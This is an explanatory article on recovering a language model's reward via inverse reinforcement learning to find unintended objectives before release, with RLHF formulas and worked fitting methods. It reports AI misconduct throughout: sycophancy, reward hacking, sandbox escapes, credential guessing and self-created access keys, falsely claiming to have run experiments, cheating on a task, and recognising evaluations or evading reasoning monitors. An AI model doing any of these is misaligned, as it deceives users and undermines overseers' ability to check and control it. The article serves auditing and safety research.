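# Recovering a model's reward to detect unintended objectives before deployment

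## Rewards, trained models and inverse reinforcement learning

Reward recovery describes a trained AI model by the score it appears to maximise. An analyst collects examples of the model's behaviour and infers a scoring function, called the recovered reward, that would explain the behaviour as an attempt to score highly. The underlying technique, inverse reinforcement learning, developed in robotics and in the modelling of human and animal behaviour. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, and some propose using it to audit a model before release, by recovering the reward and checking whether that reward favours anything nobody intended. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text, recovered a reward from each model's outputs, and proposed the method as a diagnostic tool for safety audits.

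How much such an audit can reveal depends on what a reward does during training and on what people mean by the reward a model "has".

### Language models as policies

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one using those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The color of the sky". The model picks "is" and then, with "is" now part of the text, picks "blue".

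Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores, called rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens and whose situation is the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most other concepts from reinforcement learning also apply to language models, but Sun and van der Schaar stress that the reward is an exception. A game of Go ends with a winner, which can determine the reward, but a chat reply comes with no score, so the developer has to supply one.

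### How training uses a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes the score from human judgements. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a number $r(x,y)$ such that the gap between two numbers predicts the annotators' choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice, annotators are equally likely to prefer either response when the gap is 0. They have a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response when the gap is 1, and a 95% chance when it is 3. For code and mathematics, a program can often score the responses instead, for instance by running tests.

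Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the developer maximised the score alone, the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

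Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over those prompts and over the policy's responses to them. The policy $\pi$ is the model under training; its final version is the tuned model. The function $r$ is the training reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the same model at an earlier stage, after it has learned to imitate example answers and before reinforcement learning begins. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that the reference model would seldom write. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of that drift. (Some papers put the constant the other way up, so that a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.)

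The problem has an exact solution, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives in its standard form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal tuned model is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, the reference model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward for agreeing is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model agrees about 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it agrees about 65% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. If the reference model instead agrees only once in a thousand answers, the tuned model with $\beta = 0.5$ still agrees less than 1% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*,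 prove the general result behind this arithmetic and point out that practical training algorithms only approximate the exact solution.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind, teaching machines skills by demonstration and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Auditing a language model resembles the second use, although the model is an artificial system.

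*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) builds its introduction around an example from motorway driving. A car on the slip road wants to merge, and the driver already in the lane can brake, hold speed or accelerate. An analyst can't see how much this driver cares about a safe gap compared with a few lost seconds, but can use recordings of many merges to estimate the weights on safety and speed that make the recorded choices look sensible. Those weights are a reward function, and they let the analyst predict what the driver would do at a junction that is not in the recordings, which a list of past manoeuvres would not. Ng and Russell, in a passage that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

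In an audit, the tuned model takes the place of the driver, prompts replace traffic situations, and responses replace manoeuvres. As in the original setting, one difficulty is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Three meanings of "the model's reward"

Joselowitz and colleagues describe their target both as the reward that guided a model's training and as the reward an agent is implicitly optimising. These need not be the same function, though they are easy to confuse. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw the distinctions an auditor needs.

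The training reward, also called the base objective, is the criterion the training process used to select the model. It shapes the model during training, but once training ends, the model's outputs depend on its own workings and no longer on the reward.

The behavioural objective summarises what the model does. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, so the reward an auditor recovers is an estimate of it. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, because a trivial function that gives 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else fits its behaviour. Fitting some reward to a model therefore doesn't prove that the model pursues anything. The fit becomes informative when a short description, such as "agrees with the user", accounts for a great deal of varied behaviour.

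A model may also have a goal in a stronger sense, a criterion it represents internally and uses to search among possible outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective. Whether a model has one depends on its internal structure, and many models may have none. Training on a reward also does not guarantee that the reward becomes the model's goal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A model can earn high reward throughout training without being a reward optimizer in this sense.

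OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why these distinctions matter. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its behavioural evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

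In a simplified version of the case, a developer trains a model purely on predicted user approval and the result is a flatterer. The training reward is predicted approval, which probably also favours accuracy to some degree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that one widely used set of human preference data somewhat favours responses that match the user's beliefs, and that a reward model also favours truthful ones, other things being equal. The reward function that best summarises the tuned model's behaviour could be cruder, such as a large bonus for agreeing with any opinion in the prompt and almost none for being right. Internally, the model might represent the goal of pleasing the user and choose its words to achieve it, or it might have no goal, only a habit of praising and affirming.

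These possibilities all lead to much the same text on ordinary prompts, but to different text when a user says they can't stand being humoured and want to hear where they are wrong. A model that works out what will please this user will correct them, because approval now depends on it, while a model that merely has a habit of agreeing will keep agreeing. A recovered reward that consists of a bonus for agreement correctly describes only the second model.

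An auditor wants the behavioural summary, provided it also holds for prompts that weren't used to estimate it. The auditor usually doesn't need to recover the training reward, because the developer already has it, though it is useful for comparison. If the model has an internal goal, such a summary must make the same predictions as that goal, at least across the situations the auditor cares about. If the model has no internal goal, there is nothing further to recover, but a habit of flattery can still do damage.

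### Unintended objectives and where they come from

An unintended objective is something the model systematically pursues that its developer did not want it to pursue. "Pursues" here describes behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, and explicitly does not require the model to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it.

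One source of unintended objectives is a flawed training reward. Reward hacking means earning a high training reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a boat in a racing game learned to score well by spinning in circles and collecting power-ups instead of racing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition, which contrasts a proxy reward with the true one. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates their criterion, a proxy is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. In an audit, the training reward is the proxy, and the true reward is what the developer intended, which usually nobody has managed to write down.

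*Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also use the term for a model that cheats on a task given in its prompt. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a fine-tuning script without changing what the script did, the model copied the reference model and added random noise to the weights to imitate fine-tuning. Such cheating may come from a flawed training reward, but it can also arise without one. A model can also exploit its training reward without cheating on a stated task, as when it learns flattery from approval ratings. An audit of the reward looks for exploitation of the training reward.

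A model can also acquire an unintended objective when the training reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a model competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that got stuck in a corner would not be an example, because it would not be pursuing any goal competently. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model, without reinforcement learning. They showed the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, in which the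 computer asks for the missing values before answering. The model then asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

A model may flatter users because its reward favoured flattery or because it learned a goal that its reward did not support, and the explanation may differ from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so flattery on those prompts is reward hacking. On most of the others the reward favoured correction, and a model that flattered there would have learned a goal that its reward did not support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three sets of preference data, annotators' preferred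 responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An auditor who recovers a bonus for agreement therefore still has to find out whether it applies when the user is wrong.

The distinction also determines the remedy. If the training reward and the recovered reward both score the bad behaviour highly, the developer has to change the training reward. Shapira and colleagues derive one such correction, a penalty on answers that endorse a false belief. If only the recovered reward scores it highly, the developer probably needs to change the training prompts instead. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Detecting the problem requires prompts that differ from the training prompts in the relevant respect, because when the coin is always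 at the end of the level, running to the end and fetching the coin are the same behaviour.

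## Reasons to audit the objective as well as the outputs

In the CoinRun experiments, the researchers knew which feature of the levels to change. A developer about to release a language model usually doesn't know which features of the training prompts matter, so it tests the model in as many situations as it can. Reward recovery would add an estimate of the objective behind the model's behaviour. Whether that is worth the extra work depends partly on how much the developer finds with existing checks.

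### How developers check models before release

A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with looser and stricter safeguards respectively. Its broadest alignment check is an automated behavioural audit. An older Claude model, the investigator, is given one of about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios and probes the model under test. It can write the developer's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as sycophancy or false claims to have finished a task. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions per model, and a session can contain dozens of conversations. Claude Mythos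 5 served both as an investigator and as the judge, so it may miss the same problems in both roles.

Anthropic also monitors the model's use inside the company, screens training episodes for reward hacking and examines the model's internals with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a description in English. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one of its two strategies had won decisively in its test runs, although it had no means of running code. The tool's descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar range of checks, including tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and deceives users, simulations of deployment based on the company's own coding traffic, and outside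 alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Outside testing sometimes leads developers to change a model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them.

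Anthropic acknowledges that its audit may miss behaviour in very long tasks, work alongside other models, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs. An outside partner, not the internal audit, caught Fable 5.1 using a compiler to read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Some behaviours are too rare to characterise in any feasible number of sessions, which Anthropic considers an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluation.

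Even a clear result can be hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. The newest model may respect boundaries more, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test, and the escape rate alone doesn't show which. OpenAI has a similar problem. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6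 Astra did, and in some tests is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### The September 2026 commitments

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor should then assess the controls, and a committee of the board should oversee the whole process. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* points out that the accord has no legal weight. In December the companies set deadlines of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027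 for having minimum internal standards for technical safety controls. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An external auditor could thoroughly assess a company's controls, as the accord sets out, without ever examining what objective the model pursues.

Evaluators are cautious about their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much "outside of the specific settings" tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that groups of agents add further sources of variation. SecureBio had only four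 business days with GPT-6 Astra, while an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Mallen nevertheless thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't doing so to serve a long-term goal beyond it.

Mallen worries that results from tested settings may not extend to untested ones. Partly for this reason, *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) proposes reward recovery as a complement to audits of outputs. An inferred objective might expose shortcuts and ambiguities that the outputs alone don't show. Four arguments for adding reward recovery should be considered separately because they fail in different ways.

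### Predicting behaviour on untested prompts

Tests cover a tiny fraction of the situations a released model will meet. If the recovered reward captures what the model's behaviour is aimed at, an auditor can use it to predict behaviour in untested situations, as the analyst of motorway merges could predict driving at a new junction.

A sceptic will object that the auditor computed the reward from the model's behaviour, so it can't contain any information that the behaviour doesn't. The sceptic may add that some reward fits the behaviour of any object, even a bottle cap, and that anyone who wants to know what the model does on a new prompt can run the model on it.

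Both points are correct, but neither helps an auditor decide which new prompt to run. If a recovered reward includes a large bonus for agreement, the auditor can test whether the model agrees even when agreement does harm, for example with a user who has decided to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A straight line fitted to twenty measurements also contains nothing beyond the measurements and the assumption of straightness, yet it can be used to predict the twenty-first, though the prediction may be wrong. An auditor can test the sceptic's doubt by fitting the reward on some prompts, using it to predict the responses to others, and comparing those predictions with ones from a cruder method, such as assuming that the model will do whatever it did on the most similar tested prompt. If the reward predicts no better than the cruder method, the sceptic is right about that reward.

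The case for auditing the objective is strongest for rare behaviour, provided the auditor has the model's probabilities as well as its text. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, training raised the rate at which a model agreed with a mistaken belief from 0.1% of answers to about 0.7%. An auditor who draws 100 samples from the tuned model has a 48% chance of never seeing it agree. But an auditor who thinks to check an agreeing answer can compare its probability before and after training, and see that training made it about seven times more likely. The auditor can then look for prompts where agreement was less rare before training.

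### Comparing a model with its written specification

Developers increasingly write specifications of how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's is its constitution, and the judge in the automated audit scores departures from it, among other things. But an audit produces many thousands of conversations, far more than anyone can read closely. A reward with a handful of named, weighted terms would fit on a page, so a reviewer could check it against the specification for conflicts.

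The judge's scores also fit on a page, and Anthropic already has them. It's fair to ask what a set of weights would add.

Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores often reflect the mix of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. Suppose a model's recovered reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 for agreeing with the user, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that was equally likely to agree or disagree. When the user is wrong, this model endorses the mistake 62% of the time. In a test where one user in ten is wrong, about 6% of the transcripts contain a false endorsement, which might look like an occasional lapse. In a test where half the users are wrong, the figure is 31%. The reward weights are the same in both tests, and they conflict with any specification that puts accuracy before agreement.

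Condensing transcripts into reward weights helps only if a person can recognise the features being weighted. The reward that Bou and colleagues fit is a weighted sum of features from a pretrained text encoder, which have no names like "accuracy". Condensing also hides rare behaviour. One compiler exploit in thousands of trials would barely change any weight, though it may be the transcript a reviewer most needs to see. Auditing the objective therefore can't replace reading unusual transcripts.

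### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a user became heavily dependent on an early version of Mythos 5.1 over many simulated months of emotional support. The model handled this well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and continuing to point them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations included "reward-model scoring example". Anthropic doesn't regard this or its similar findings as signs of significant misalignment.

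Some auditors want to know a model's objective even when it behaves well, because a behavioural test covers only its responses. A model that aims to help the user and one that aims to please a grader can respond the same way during a test but differently when no grader seems to be present. Anyone relying on the good behaviour after release therefore needs evidence about which aim the model has.

Reward recovery is also a behavioural method, so it cannot distinguish the two objectives if they lead to the same outputs on every prompt in the data. In the emotional support case, the suspicion came from a tool for reading activations, not from an inferred reward.

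An auditor can get around part of this by varying a cue that matters under only one of the objectives. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, changed who the user appeared to be while keeping the tasks the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models, so auditors have to find the difference by comparing behaviour. A reward fitted to such paired prompts could include a term for the user's apparent identity, and the term's weight would measure how much that identity matters.

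Reward recovery can expose a wrong reason only if that reason has changed an output somewhere in the data, which weakens the argument for auditing the objective as well as the outputs. Interpretability complements it because it can help identify which cue to vary in a behavioural experiment. The experiment is still needed to test that cue, since the autoencoder's descriptions are generated by a model and may be wrong.

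### Auditors without the training reward

The companies that signed the accord are now hiring outsiders, who may never see the training reward. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, he said Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary information from what they publish, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Outsiders can still see the model's outputs, and reward recovery works from those outputs, so they can use it to form an independent view of what the training favoured.

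Recovering the reward might seem a roundabout way to get something the developer already has. The developer can score any response exactly with its reward model, whereas an outsider gets an estimate with errors in it. On this view, the outsider should demand access to the reward model instead.

Access to the reward model would help, but the tuned model may have learned something else, as the CoinRun agent did. Anthropic's computer-use training shows what reviewing episodes and checking environments can each find. Some training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. The scoring favoured attempts in which the model guessed common credentials such as "admin123" or, in extreme cases, created new access keys for itself. Staff noticed this relatively early in the run by reviewing episodes by hand. A full check then found that around half of the computer-use environments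 rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. Earlier checks had missed this because they used older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the hacks, and because nobody rechecked old environments after the checks improved.

Looking at the scoring could therefore identify the faulty environments, but only the models' behaviour could show how far the habit had spread. So Anthropic tested its models on login screens in environments that had not had this fault in training. All of its production models tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. These results show that the habit extends beyond the faulty environments, but not that this training run caused it, since the earlier models guessed as consistently as the new one.

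The example also suggests that a developer may have no single reward model to read. A large training run can combine many environments, each with its own way of scoring, and nobody may have one function that summarises their joint effect. A recovered reward could therefore be informative even to a developer who has every scoring rule.

### What each level of access allows

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) summarises three kinds of access that auditors commonly distinguish, though reward recovery needs a finer division. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, source code and training procedures, and "outside-the-box" access adds context such as the training data.

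| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Choose prompts, collect responses, and fit a reward by comparing them with another model's responses | The probability of responses that rarely or never turn up |
| Token probabilities | Compute how likely the model is to give any response the auditor writes down | The model's internal workings |
| Weights | Run the model without the product's filters, read its activations, and test how further training changes it | What the model was like before the training stage under audit |
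| Reference model | Separate what the training stage changed from what was there before | Objectives that the reference model already had |
| Training checkpoints | Find out when a behaviour appeared and whether it was still growing | Which part of the scoring favoured it |
| Reward model | Score the same responses with the training reward and compare the result with the recovered reward | Whether the tuned model learned that reward, which only its behaviour can show |

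The rows aren't a strict ladder. An auditor might have full weights for the tuned model and no reference model at all, which is a worse position for reward recovery than it sounds. Even the method of Bou and colleagues, which needs only text from the model under audit, pairs each of its responses with one from a baseline model to the same prompt. An auditor without the true reference model has to use a substitute, $\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}$. The simplest recovered reward, the log-ratio reward, is the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned model is than the reference model to give a response. With a substitute it becomes

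$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is what the auditor wants. The second is the difference between the substitute and the true reference model. It does not depend on the training under audit, and the auditor can't subtract it without the reference model.

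Even with the right reference model, the comparison covers only the stage of training between the two models. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In long coding tasks, it did so in most episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate barely changed afterwards. An auditor who compared the models from before and after that stage would find little sign of this behavior, although it was common in both. Earlier checkpoints would help to locate where it began.

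A more mundane risk is that samples may come from the wrong model. When the filters on Fable 5.1 block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. In one Anthropic test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in task materials, this happened in 23% of all attempts and about half of the coding attempts. Ordinary prompts probably trigger it much less often, but an auditor who collected responses through the public product could still fit one reward to the behaviour of two models. SecureBio avoided this kind of confusion in its tests because OpenAI gave it several variants of the same model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards.

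Some evaluators may soon have much wider access. Anthropic announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, although NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless to them as none. To recover a reward, an auditor needs someone at the company to explain which of a training run's many checkpoints is the right reference model and which of its many scoring rules applied at each stage.

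## How a reward is estimated from a model's outputs

Once an auditor has the tuned model and the right reference model, estimating a reward takes five steps.

1. Choose prompts that cover the situations of interest.
2. Sample responses to every prompt from both models, with the same sampling settings.
3. Choose a reward family, the set of scoring functions to search. It might contain every weighted sum of eight named features, or every function that a small neural network can compute.
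4. Fit the reward by finding the member of the family that best accounts for the differences between the two models' responses.
5. Validate the reward on prompts that played no part in the fit.

Recovering a model's reward is in one respect easier than recovering a driver's. A car's next position depends on other drivers, but in text generation, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) simplifies further by treating a whole response as a single action.

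### The log-ratio reward

If training had found the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the reward would follow directly from the two models' probabilities. Taking logarithms of the formula for that optimum and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) identified this mapping between policies and rewards and used it for training. The method substitutes the right-hand side of the equation for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Because $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when two responses are compared. The developer can then train on human preferences without building a reward model. An auditor applies the same equation to a finished model.

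Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan and only three responses are possible.

| Response | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.51 | −0.051 |
| Flattering answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | −0.069 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the flattering answer's reward is 0.12 higher than the plain answer's, which is 0.018 higher than the refusal's. Only these gaps are meaningful, because adding the same number to all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can recover only the ratio between the gaps, the first being 6.6 times the second. The tuned model gives the plain answer three times as often as it refuses, but the two rewards are close because the reference model already gave the plain answer two and a half times as often.

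The developer may be able to supply $\beta$, but its value can change during a training run. When Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) retrain a model in *IR³*, they start $\beta$ at 0.1 and let it adjust to keep the drift near a target. If training stops short of the optimum, the log-ratios will also usually understate the reward gaps.

A log-ratio can be computed for any two models, even a model and a copy of it with random noise added to the weights. A log-ratio alone is therefore not evidence that a model has an objective.

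Response length can also distort the estimate. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so an average shift of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. That is about four times the gap between the flattering and plain answers above, and it may reflect only a slight change of style.

Computing log-ratios requires token probabilities from both models. An auditor who has only samples could instead count how often each of the three responses appears. With 100 samples from each model, the estimated gap between flattery and plain answers (1.20 before multiplying by $\beta$) has a standard error of about 0.32, and the gap between plain answers and refusals (0.18) has a standard error of about 0.45. The auditor could be fairly confident that training favoured flattery over plain answers, but couldn't tell whether it favoured plain answers over refusals. Longer,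 real responses almost never repeat, so counting fails and the auditor has to fit a function that gives similar scores to similar texts.

### Maximum margin

The fitting methods start from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with $y^{+}$ from the tuned model and $y^{-}$ from the reference model. They treat $y^{+}$ as the preferred response, although nobody has compared the two. In the worked example, the tuned model's response has the higher reward in 48% of random pairs, the two responses are the same in 35%, and the reference model's response has the higher reward in 17%. The methods differ in how they handle that 17%.

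The maximum-margin method looks for a reward under which $y^{+}$ beats $y^{-}$ by at least a fixed margin $M$. Patel and colleagues use the standard loss for it:

$$\max(0,\;M-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\hat r(x,y^{+})-\hat r(x,y^{-})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the recovered reward. The loss for a pair is zero if $\hat r$ scores the tuned model's response at least $M$ higher than the other response, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The auditor chooses $M$, which sets the scale of the reward, so $\beta$ can't be inferred from that scale. The method needs only text from both models and access to an encoder, a network that turns each response into a list of numbers. Joselowitz and colleagues use the base model as the encoder, which requires its weights, but an auditor can use a public encoder instead.

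The method assumes that the tuned model's response is the better one in each pair. If some pairs are reversed, it can still identify the best response but may lose the rest of the ranking. In the worked example with $M = 1$, the loss is lowest when the flattering answer's reward is exactly 1 higher than the other two answers' rewards, which are equal. The plain answer's true lead over the refusal is lost because it is small, and including it would raise the loss on the reversed pairs by more than it would lower the loss on the others.

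Joselowitz and colleagues give a different loss, which is $-\Delta$ for a correctly ordered pair and $-2\Delta$ for a wrongly ordered one, so mistakes count double. This loss has no margin beyond which it stops falling, so once most pairs are in the right order, scaling up all the weights lowers it further. The fit therefore needs a limit on the size of the weights, such as the one in the paper's algorithm. They also paired non-toxic responses from the tuned model with toxic ones from the base model. This removes most of the misleading pairs, but an auditor who picks pairs by toxicity will tend to recover a reward about toxicity, whatever else the training changed.

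Patel and colleagues keep all the pairs and require a larger margin on "failures", the pairs that the current reward misorders or nearly ties. They prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. But in the worked example, even the true reward misorders 17% of the pairs, and requiring a larger margin on those pulls the estimate away from the true reward.

### Bradley-Terry and maximum entropy

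The second method replaces the fixed margin with a probability. Its loss is the one that developers use to train reward models on human preferences:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the scale of the reward. Patel and colleagues call this the maximum-entropy version, after a tradition in inverse reinforcement learning that Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Generalist Reward Models*. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and this method looks for one that implies as little as possible about situations the data do not cover. It assumes that a model gives each response with a probability that rises exponentially with the response's reward, so the model doesn't always give its best response. The original formulation searches for a reward and the strongest competing policy under that reward at the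 same time, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. Li, Xu and colleagues describe comparing pairs as the tractable shortcut.

Reversed pairs help this method estimate the size of the reward gap. In the worked example, the tuned model's answer is flattering and the reference model's is plain in 30% of all pairs ($0.6 \times 0.5$), and the reverse is true in 9% ($0.3 \times 0.3$). The odds are 3.33 to 1, and the logarithm of 3.33 is 1.20, the same gap that the probabilities gave. With $\tau = 1$, enough data and a flexible enough reward, the method recovers the log-ratio from samples alone, up to a constant for each prompt. It needs the same access as maximum margin.

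If responses are so long that no text ever repeats, a flexible reward function can learn to tell the two models' outputs apart on every training pair, and the loss keeps falling as the scores grow without limit. The auditor has to penalise large weights or stop training early, and the size of the gaps between scores depends partly on that decision.

### Contrastive classification

The third method turns the fit into an identification task. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues mix one response from the tuned model with $K$ responses from the reference model, and train a network to give the tuned model's response the highest score. The loss is

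$$-\log\frac{\exp\hat r(x,y^{+})}{\exp\hat r(x,y^{+})+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\hat r(x,y^{-}_{j})}$$

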